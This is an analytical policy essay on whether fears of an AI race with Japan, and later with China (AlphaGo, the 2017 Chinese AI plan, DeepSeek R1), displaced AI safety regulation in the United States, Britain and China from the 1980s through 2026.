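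Fear of Japan increased spending on more capable computers, but there is no evidence that it took money away from safety work that anyone had planned to fund. DARPA, a military research agency, probably would not have paid for research on restraint even if Japan had never announced its project. CPSR's own main concern was nuclear war with the Soviet Union.

### When the money ran short

Strategic Computing ran into trouble for reasons that had little to do with Japan. Reagan's tax cuts had not brought in the revenue he predicted, and in 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit law, which largely stopped the defense buildup and disrupted the program. Companies that had bought expert systems were also finding them disappointing. By the end of the decade, AI was entering another "winter", a period of pessimism and low funding like the one in the 1970s.

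Fear of Japan persisted while AI funding declined, so relief about Japan cannot explain the decline. In the late 1980s, DARPA was helping to pay for Sematech, a consortium meant to protect American chipmakers from Japanese competition, and Japan's economy did not collapse until the early 1990s. Researchers had used the alarm to help get money, but they could not rely on it to protect them from a budget crisis or from their own promises. To win over Congress, Cooper had insisted on specific military machines and a timetable, even though Kahn thought nobody could schedule discoveries.

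American computer experts later called the Fifth Generation a failure. Garvey points out that they did not hold MCC, Strategic Computing, Alvey or ESPRIT to the same standard. One participant at a 1985 conference had already declared Strategic Computing a success because "We've got the money." According to Roland and Shiman, Strategic Computing never achieved machine intelligence but produced some remarkable technical advances. They write that its managers dropped the weaker parts and continued the stronger ones under the name "high performance computing".

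## Did AlphaGo start a race between China and the United States?

AlphaGo's victories probably made AI a higher priority for the Chinese government, but officials already had AI plans under way and would probably have written a national one anyway. The plan they published in July 2017 had an effect in Washington that is easier to trace. Prominent Americans cited it as proof of a race. One of them, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, later led a commission that called for more military AI and tighter controls on chip technology.

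### The Sputnik story

In the 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee described AlphaGo's wins as China's Sputnik moment. More than 280 million people in China watched the program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, and less than two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee conceded that the excitement "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik, but thought it had set off a lasting AI boom.

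The comparison of AlphaGo to Sputnik predates the book. When the plan came out, the *New York Times* reported that two professors who had advised the government on it called AlphaGo a Sputnik moment. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) repeats their account, and American readers could also read it in Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017). The professors were well placed to know, but the newspaper did not name them, as Quartz noted, and a great deal of later writing seems to rest on their anonymous account.

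Some people who spread the story also had reasons to promote it. Kai-Fu Lee ran a Beijing venture capital fund that stood to gain from enthusiasm about AI. The defense analyst Gregory Allen wanted Washington to take China's strategy seriously. In a December 2017 article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he wrote that China had learned from AlphaGo that AI would decide future economic and military power, and that China was behind the West.

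Independent evidence suggests that the first match made an impression. Ding reports that Chinese web searches for "artificial intelligence" reached their 2016 peak just after Lee Sedol's defeat. The next month, military thinkers, including some from the Central Military Commission, attended a workshop on what the match meant for command and decision-making. Six weeks before the national plan appeared, *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) described the Chinese military's interest in "intelligentized" warfare.

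Ke Jie's match is a weaker candidate for a Sputnik moment, because the Chinese government blocked live coverage of it.

### What Beijing had already planned

Most of the dates below come from Ding's study.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The Pentagon announces a new technology strategy, and China's military responds by investing more in AI |
| 2015 | The State Council starts "Internet Plus", a campaign to bring the internet into other industries |
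| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three Chinese agencies issue a five-year robotics plan |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year AI plan |
| July 2016 | China announces 15 science "megaprojects", none of them on AI |
| October 2016 | The Obama White House publishes the first of three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | China adds "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" as a 16th megaproject |
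| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 8, 2017 | Officials complete the national AI plan, and release it on July 20 |

Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have produced the plan. Officials finished the text, which lists hundreds of tasks, about six weeks after his last game. China's long-term science plan of February 2006 took years to write. About 2,000 bureaucrats, researchers and business managers worked on it, and by the fall of 2004 prominent Chinese scientists were already criticizing a draft in *Nature*. The AI plan covered a narrower field and may have taken much less time to write, but the match can hardly have affected more than its wording or the timing of its release.

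The match against Lee Sedol came sixteen months before the plan, early enough to have influenced it. However, some of the measures that followed the match had earlier origins. CSET's translation of the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* shows that the four agencies wrote the May 2016 plan to carry out a State Council document from 2015, and that they were already aiming for an AI market worth hundreds of billions of yuan. Local governments also acted without waiting for national instructions. In June 2017, Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for its AI industry.

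AI was not on the list of megaprojects, which usually bring a lot of grant money, that China announced four months after Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo in March 2016. The omission would be odd if the match had shocked officials into acting at once, although the list may have been nearly final by March. China added AI the following February, so something had raised its standing in the meantime.

AlphaGo may have had a delayed effect, but the three reports on AI that the Obama administration published in late 2016 are another plausible influence. Ding writes that Chinese searches for AI jumped when the first one came out. Some analysts saw similarities between the reports and the Chinese plan, as the title of CNAS's *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) shows. Ding cautions that Americans may overrate their own influence by assuming that Chinese officials interpret events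 as Americans would.

The AI 2.0 proposal came from the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Pan Yunhe, the engineer behind it, mentioned AlphaGo as a notable breakthrough but based his case mainly on big data, cheap sensors and the needs of China's cities, hospitals and factories. According to CSET, he became head of the national plan's advisory committee in November 2017.

Beijing's internal politics also helped to produce the plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) attributes the plan to a Ministry of Science and Technology that was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. The May 2016 plan had divided responsibility among four agencies. The national plan put its implementation office inside the ministry and did not mention the other three. But by the time the office opened, 15 agencies had a role in it.

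The other main motive was economic. Creemers and colleagues call the plan "not a moonshot", because China's leaders hoped AI would help with many domestic problems at once, including the cost of health care for an aging population. Ding also considers economic benefit the main immediate reason for China's interest in AI. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), the science vice-minister likewise presented the plan as part of a broader strategy of growth through innovation. This explanation is weak evidence on its own, because an official would be unlikely to admit that AlphaGo had frightened the government, but the earlier plans support it.

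Without AlphaGo, China would probably still have published a national AI plan, perhaps a year or two later and with less attention from its top leaders. The match may have mattered most to the military, which started discussing it within weeks.

### What the plan promised on safety

The State Council did describe AI as a contest, calling it "a new focus of international competition" and saying that China must "firmly seize the strategic initiative" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It also called AI a new engine of economic development and admitted that China lacked major original research and high-end chips. The document's opening review of the strategic situation does not mention AlphaGo.

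The plan set targets for law and ethics alongside those for technology and industry.

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | First norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some fields | 400 billion yuan | First set of AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI's safety |
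| 2030 | The world's main center of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan | A more complete system of laws and ethical norms |

These were ambitious numbers for an industry that one research firm valued at about 10 billion yuan in 2016. The legal targets were much vaguer, but the plan described what the rules might cover. The State Council wanted research on who is liable when AI causes harm, a way to trace decisions back to whoever was responsible, and plans for emergencies involving AI. It wanted supervisors to follow an algorithm from its design to its use, and it proposed a shared platform for testing AI products and certifying them as safe. It also promised to work with other countries on common problems, including "robot alienation and safety supervision".

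Creemers and colleagues called this attention to regulation and ethics "uncommonly foresighted". But the State Council's idea of safety also included maintaining social stability, in which it gave AI an "irreplaceable role", and it wanted AI to detect changes in how groups of people think. It listed jobs as the main near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one, so this was not a program for preventing catastrophes from very powerful AI.

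The growth targets got a quick response. MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) describes the plan as more a wish list than a blueprint for local officials, who win promotion partly by delivering what Beijing wants. The Communist Party chief of a development zone in Nanjing, for instance, could put 8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund. Chinese companies also received 48 percent of the world's investment in AI startups in 2017, up from 11 percent in 2016. Kai-Fu Lee treats this increase as a response to the plan, but the plan came out more than halfway through 2017.

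The safety clauses led to little at first. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation. It attributes this partly to a belief that China had to develop AI quickly to stay competitive, an effect that critics of race framing would expect. But the technology was also new, and nobody had yet worked out how to regulate it.

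China adopted binding AI rules only after its leaders had grown more confident. By the early 2020s, many in the Communist Party thought China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, and Singer and Sheehan argue that this made the drawbacks of regulation seem acceptable. The first big rules mainly controlled information, such as what recommendation algorithms showed people, rather than dangerous capabilities. Singer and Sheehan see a recurring pattern in which Beijing loosens control when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. If they are right, Chinese regulation depends more on whether leaders fear losing than on competition itself.

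Chinese experts were meanwhile debating AI safety themselves. Ding describes a 2017 book by the research institute of the internet company Tencent. The book discussed the Asilomar principles, guidelines that researchers drew up in California that January, and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. Other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such talk.

### How Americans read the plan

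Few Americans had paid much attention to the matches in Seoul, according to Kai-Fu Lee, but the plan alarmed technologists and defense officials. MacroPolo reports that Schmidt cited it as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States, and that high-ranking military leaders called it evidence of a new space race. In November 2017 Schmidt, by then chairman of Google's parent company, gave a warning that *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), an article from the think tank CNAS, called a "wake-up call". Four days after that article, CNAS published *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* (2017), which urged the United States to match the Chinese effort.

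These readers concentrated on the headline targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. In the English version, MacroPolo counted 530 words in the section on those targets and 6,704 in the list of detailed tasks, which included smart fisheries and better parcel sorting. Anyone who read only the targets could easily mistake a broad domestic program for a drive to beat America. But the targets were real, and a country can pursue world leadership and domestic improvements in the same plan.

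Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Schmidt chaired it. He is therefore one link between the Chinese plan and the commission. Another is the commission's final report of March 2021, which warned that "China’s plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans".

Transformer lists the commission's main recommendations: more federal money for AI research, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on the machines that make chips. The commissioners also recommended safety measures. They called for better testing of AI systems, and they wanted the United States to affirm that only humans could order the use of nuclear weapons and to ask Russia and China for the same promise. But they opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons. An earlier comparison with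 President Biden's 2023 order also showed that they gave much more space to military uses of AI than to regulation.

The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which was less than a fivefold increase. The commission is only one likely cause, because companies such as Palantir and Scale AI were also citing China to lobby for a larger budget, and both won large Pentagon contracts in those years.

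The commission closed in October 2021, but Schmidt and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, immediately started a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, says that in 2022 the successor argued for "non-regulatory approaches to governance" of AI. The institute treats this as evidence that a permanent institution was now promoting race talk and arguing against regulation.

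That judgment needs two qualifications. The commission itself had called the concentration of AI in a few large companies a threat to American competitiveness, a view those companies would not have welcomed. And the Biden administration rejected the claim that America needed giant companies to compete, saying in its July 2021 order on competition that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

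### From the commission to the chip controls

The Biden administration's export controls of October 2022 are the most consequential policy in this chain. They covered chipmaking machines, as the commission had recommended, and also advanced chips. Transformer, citing an investigation by WIRED, traces the policy to a small group whose careers had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. At least one of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers in the White House.

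Matheny's career and the recommendation on chipmaking machines make it plausible that the commission's work influenced the controls, but the controls might have happened without it. The Trump administration had already restricted chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei, and officials of both parties had worried for years about American technology in Chinese weapons. ChatGPT came out a month after the controls, so it did not cause them. The link between AlphaGo and the controls is not very strong, because it depends on a Chinese plan that would probably have existed anyway and an American commission that had many other reasons to worry about China.

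Matheny's career also suggests that concern about a race and concern about safety can go together. Before working on national security, Matheny studied threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Someone who fears very powerful AI could support the controls because they might slow its development in China or preserve an American lead that would allow time for caution.

The controls also influenced China's AI rules. According to Singer and Sheehan, they had only a modest effect on Chinese AI at first, because companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the limits. But nobody knew that in late 2022, when the controls seemed to threaten the future of Chinese AI. The release of ChatGPT then made Chinese companies appear to have fallen behind. Beijing responded by becoming more willing to trade some control over AI for faster progress,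 and in July 2023 it softened its draft rules on generative AI.

This is the best evidence in the episode that a measure meant to win a race weakened a rival's rules, but it is heavily confounded. The Chinese economy was in trouble, with youth unemployment reaching 21.3 percent in June 2023, and both Baidu and Chinese scholars had pressed for changes to the draft. The draft also required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which was impossible. Regulators would probably have had to drop that requirement even if American chips had kept arriving.

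### Safety research grew at the same time

Race talk did not simply crowd out safety. As alarm about China spread, long-term AI safety research was growing quickly from a very small base, for reasons unrelated to China. In January 2015, more than a year before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to a new center at Berkeley in 2016 and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. These donors were worried about what advanced AI might do, whoever built it.

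The Asilomar principles, which came out of the same concern, asked AI developers to cooperate so that nobody would cut corners on safety, and warned against an arms race in autonomous weapons. They appeared six months before China published its plan, so at least some researchers were worried about racing before the plan gave Americans their main evidence of a race.

The growth of safety research doesn't show that race framing was harmless, because safety funding might have grown faster if governments had been less preoccupied with China. But philanthropists paid for most of the early safety research, while the alarm about China mainly affected public budgets. Those budgets included almost no money for safety research in 2017, so any loss would have been in programs that governments never started.

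## What changed after DeepSeek in 2025, and what had already been decided?

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI a week before the alarm over DeepSeek, so the alarm cannot have caused the revocation, though officials later used it to defend the decision. Over the next six months, the American and British governments renamed their AI safety institutes and refused to sign an international declaration, and the White House published a plan to win an AI race. The change of government explains most of the American decisions better than DeepSeek does, and some allied governments began turning against AI regulation as early as 2023.

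### From R1 to the "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. The company described the model's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1" and let anyone download it, adapt it and sell the result (DeepSeek, 2025).

Trump took office the same day and signed an order canceling 78 of the previous administration's orders and memoranda. Biden's AI order was listed between orders on vaccination requirements for federal workers and sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In the text of the order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), Trump complained about diversity programs, open borders, "climate extremism" and inflation, but did not mention China or an AI race.

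Other people in Washington were already talking about an AI race. The next day, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer. That week Trump also announced Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build data centers.

On January 23, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) to replace Biden's order. He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and write an action plan within 180 days. The new order did not mention China or a race either.

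The alarm began that weekend, and on Sunday, January 26, the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's free app had quickly reached the top of the App Store charts. On Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, wiping out roughly $600 billion of its value, according to Nusca (2025). American stocks as a whole lost over $1 trillion.

The market fall is poor evidence that investors thought America was losing a race, because they were worried about more than China. DeepSeek said it had trained R1 for less than $6 million, which suggested that American companies might not need to buy so many chips. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) points out that this figure left out the cost of earlier research and experiments, and that some people suspected DeepSeek had better chips than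 it admitted. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, attributed the fall to a belief that a company could follow the leaders cheaply and still "capture a lot of the gains".

Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" that day, but he also welcomed cheaper ways of building AI (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*). *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025), a January 31 essay from Andreessen's venture capital firm, described how the "crash program" that followed Sputnik led to decades of American dominance in science. The firm invests in AI companies, so it stood to gain from a similar effort.

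### Why DeepSeek can't explain the revocation

Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day in office, as he had promised more than a year earlier, at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in late 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* quotes him as saying he would do it "on day one" and would ban the use of AI to censor Americans. His stated concern was free speech. The Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024, and said that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

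Trump signed the order revoking Biden's on January 20, a week before the market fell, but the official documents could confuse someone checking the date. The government published the revocation in the Federal Register on January 28, the day after the fall. In a December 2025 order about state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump linked the revocation to his order of January 23 and said that he had ended an "attempt to paralyze this industry". But in a March 2025 report to Congress, the White House (2025) confirmed that the January 20 order had revoked Biden's. Both January 20 and January 23 were before the market fell.

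The DeepSeek alarm came too late to be a cause, but older talk of a race could have been one. Fortune (2024) describes a podcast from the previous summer in which Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, explained why they supported Trump. Andreessen worried that America would "hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead. He particularly disliked a provision of Biden's order that put AI systems above a threshold of computing power under government scrutiny. Horowitz said he and Andreessen had discussed the Republican proposals with Trump at a dinner.

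The investors may have strengthened Trump's commitment, but he had made it months before the podcast. Other critics objected to the order for reasons unrelated to China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that Biden had acted alone through a 110-page order instead of working with Congress.

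David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, used DeepSeek to justify the decision after the fact. He wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right, because Biden's order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Meyer replied that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules of its own. R1 also did not show that the order had slowed anyone, since it roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had released while the order was in force.

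The order required developers of certain powerful models to share safety test results and other information with the government (Defense One, 2024). It is hard to see how this reporting could have helped DeepSeek catch up. Sacks could have argued more convincingly that reporting requirements might lead to stricter rules later, but R1 was not evidence of that.

### Paris

Vice President JD Vance set out the new administration's views on February 11 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to safety summits in Britain and South Korea. He began by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, transcript). He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that the government would avoid excessive regulation, that AI would be free from ideological bias, and that it would create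 jobs.

Vance aimed his most detailed criticism at Europe, complaining about the cost of complying with its privacy law and about its rules on online misinformation. He also argued that large companies ask for safety regulation to protect themselves from smaller competitors. That argument was not a reaction to DeepSeek, because he had told a Senate hearing in July 2024 that overregulation would "entrench the tech incumbents".

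The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration in favor of open, inclusive and ethical AI at the end of the summit, but the United States and Britain refused. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) reported that the objection was to the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". If fear of losing to China explained the American refusal, one might expect officials to have objected to terms that would have helped China.

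The British government said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A spokesperson denied that Britain was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI welcomed the decision, partly because it would help British companies work with American partners.

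Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave the same reasons in a letter five months later and added that the government still intended to pass AI legislation. The government's explanation was at least consistent, although few governments would admit to copying an ally. Nothing in the explanation suggests that DeepSeek was the reason.

### Two institutes with new names

Three days after the summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's scientists would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the possibility of AI escaping human control. He called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic". He also set up a team on criminal misuse, such as fraud and images of child sexual abuse.

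The government narrowed the institute's mission to exclude bias and freedom of speech, but kept its research on the most severe dangers. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the institute had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee that other programs in his department would deal with bias.

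DeepSeek may even have led Britain to test more models. Less than a month after the Chinese company released a powerful open model, Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He had just praised American companies for taking security seriously. He mentioned DeepSeek only as an example of how suddenly innovation can happen and didn't say it was the reason for the instruction, but the timing and wording make a connection likely.

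On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CIO Dive quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security".

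CAISI was to pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still checking systems for safety problems, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and also look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. Kraus notes that it also had the new task of protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

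Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risks and public accountability, toward innovation, speed and competitiveness. Both views have some merit, since CAISI would still test for the dangers that most worry security officials, but a focus on "demonstrable" risks could leave out dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet. How much safety work the center does also depends on its budget and staff.

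### What the Action Plan kept

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race*, the plan Trump had ordered in January. It called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centers and more use of AI by the Pentagon, and it discouraged states from regulating AI. Kraus quotes its claim that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan also recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Commerce Department's guidelines for managing AI risks.

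But the plan also included a good deal of safety work. CAISI would work with AI companies to test frontier models for national security risks, and evaluate Chinese models too. The government would publish guidelines to help federal agencies test the AI systems they used.

DARPA would lead a research program on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its answers), controlling AI systems, and making them harder to trick. This was a notable change for the agency, whose 1983 plan for military AI had set aside no money for safety. The White House reasoned that the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behavior nobody can predict. Someone who believes in a race can easily accept this argument for safety research.

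On security, the plan proposed a center where companies and agencies could share information about AI-related cyber threats. It also recommended that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, to make it harder to build a biological weapon. The plan itself provided no money for either measure.

Talk of a race became more explicit in American policy documents between January and July.

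| Date in 2025 | Text | Reference to China or a race |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 | Revocation of Biden's order | None |
| January 23 | Replacement order | No rival named, but the goal is "global AI dominance" |
| February 11 | Vance's speech | "Authoritarian regimes" that steal AI and use it for surveillance and propaganda |
| February 14 | Kyle's speech | DeepSeek named once, and a call for democracies to "maintain our leadership" |
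| June 3 | Lutnick's statement | "Adversaries' AI systems" |
| July 23 | AI Action Plan | An opening line about "a race to achieve global dominance" |

DeepSeek may have contributed to this change in language, since the market fall gave officials a vivid example of Chinese competition. But companies were also urging the government to think this way, most clearly in the advice they submitted in March for the action plan. And Trump had adopted the goal of global dominance before the alarm over DeepSeek began. Without DeepSeek, the administration would still have published an action plan in July, and it would probably have favored deregulation.

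### Other explanations for the retreat

Kraus thinks the Trump administration's influence was the main reason democracies paid less attention to AI safety in 2025. The choice of topics to cut supports this view. Both governments dropped bias as a topic of their institutes' work, and the Action Plan targeted misinformation and diversity. These topics had little to do with the speed of AI development, but many Republicans saw them as left-wing politics. In April 2025, for example, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship. Someone who mainly wanted to beat China would have had more reason to target tests that delay the release of new models.

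Partisanship explains less well why Biden's reporting requirement ended, since the requirement was about dangerous capabilities. Companies had a direct interest in ending it, and several of Trump's advisers came from the industry. Transformer reports that Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI, that Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen's firm, and that Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, which raised a record $239 million.

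These connections gave the companies access, but they don't prove that the companies dictated the policy. MacKenzie credits industry groups and lawmakers of both parties with supporting the institute's mission, so the industry did not want to abolish all safety work. Lobbying is also hard to separate from race framing, since China was one of the lobbyists' favorite arguments.

In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose AI models, about 18 months after it had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to cover them. Neither Trump nor DeepSeek can explain this reversal, which Kraus connects to Mistral, a French AI startup founded in 2023. One of Mistral's co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that the act "could kill Mistral". The three governments argued for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could compete in the "global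 race of AI". Race framing therefore played a part in the French decision, but the worry was that Europe would be left with no leading AI companies.

Other allies were moving the same way before R1 came out. NATO started planning in 2024 to adopt new technologies more quickly, although it was still warning about the misuse of AI. The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, discussed both the benefits and the risks of AI in 2024, but their June 2025 statement on AI omitted the word "safety". That change came after both Trump's return and DeepSeek's success, so it is harder to tell from the timing what caused it. Kraus also points to lobbying and to growing evidence that AI was profitable.

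Britain and the United States both heard the news about DeepSeek in January 2025, but only the United States changed governments that month. Britain kept its research on loss of control and asked its institute to test more models, which suggests that alarm over DeepSeek did not by itself push governments to abandon safety testing. The comparison is imperfect because Britain was not competing with China for first place in AI, so British officials had less reason to think that testing would lose them the lead.

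### What R1 changed inside China

It is harder to show that R1 changed Chinese policy. If Singer and Sheehan are right that Beijing regulates AI more tightly when it feels confident, R1's success should have encouraged stricter rules. But some reasons for caution remained. DeepSeek acknowledged that its biggest problem was getting enough chips, and Sam Bresnick, a CSET researcher, told Meyer that American export controls would probably take another year or two to have their full effect.

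China's later plans mostly continued its earlier approach to AI. Matt Sheehan told Transformer that the AI+ Initiative was "very much in line with how they imagined this technology six years ago", because the Communist Party still judged AI by how useful it was for economic, political and social goals. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

The American reaction to R1 may have affected China's safety debate more than R1 itself did. The evidence for this is a complaint made in Shanghai that the Action Plan's opening line had hurt Chinese advocates of guardrails.

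## When has the race argument stopped a safety rule, and when has it failed?

The clearest case of the race argument stopping a safety measure came on May 21, 2026, when President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on testing frontier models, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Twelve days later, on June 2, he signed an almost identical order with a shorter review. In the states and in Congress, the argument has failed more often than it has succeeded. California's governor did not mention China when he vetoed a major safety bill in 2024.

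| Decision | Use of the race argument | Reason given for the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, September 2024 | Critics said it would harm American AI | It regulated models by size rather than risk | Vetoed |
| Ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Supporters said state laws would help China | Children, artists and states needed protection | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | OpenAI had said state laws could undermine national security | Safety and growth are compatible | Signed |
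| Federal order against state laws, December 2025 | Trump cited a race with adversaries | State laws slow companies down | Signed, but it could not repeal state laws |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | An industry campaign group said such laws would help China | New York and California should share a standard | Signed with amendments |
| Federal testing order, May 2026 | Trump and David Sacks cited China | It might endanger the American lead | Cancelled |
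| Revised testing order, June 2026 | Supporters said it would strengthen American leadership | Powerful models raise new security problems | Signed |

### Two California bills

SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) explains that the bill would also have imposed a form of liability for "critical harms", such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The State Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that Elon Musk supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, thought it could hurt innovation and the American AI industry. OpenAI also opposed it.

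Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although small, specialized ones could be just as dangerous. The only race he mentioned was the one "to regulate a technology still in its infancy". His concern about competition was for California's industry, and he began by boasting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also rejected the idea that California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks.

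Although politicians don't always give their real motives, Newsom had little reason to hide a fear of China, because it would have been an easy excuse for an unpopular veto.

A year later, on September 29, 2025, Newsom signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, it applied to models above a threshold of computing power, so model size can't have been his only objection to the earlier bill. The new law's strictest duties fell on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but it was much less demanding than SB 1047. Large developers had to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raised concerns, but they did not face the earlier bill's broad liability for harm. The drafters of SB 53 had also drawn on a report by experts whom Newsom recruited after the veto, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

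DeepSeek released R1 after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and before he signed SB 53, so alarm about China was greater when he signed. If that alarm had guided him, we would expect him to have signed the first bill and vetoed the second. The comparison is imperfect because the bills were so different, and fear of losing to China may have encouraged legislators to make SB 53 milder. But the cost to companies explains both decisions better than alarm about China does.

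### The fight over state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. They put the ban in Trump's budget bill, and the Senate version tied it to federal broadband money. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China.

On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version, but then decided it would leave children and musicians unprotected. Many Republican governors also objected to losing their power to legislate.

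The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the ban after the compromise collapsed. Still, Republicans controlled the Senate, and a warning about China did not keep them united when it conflicted with child safety and states' rights.

Trump then used an executive order to attempt part of what Congress had refused to do. In December 2025, he said the country was in a "race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. The task force would target laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). The next month Sacks, then still Trump's AI adviser, said that with 1,200 different state laws "we could lose the AI race", according to Fortune (2026). But a president can't overturn a state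 law without Congress or a court.

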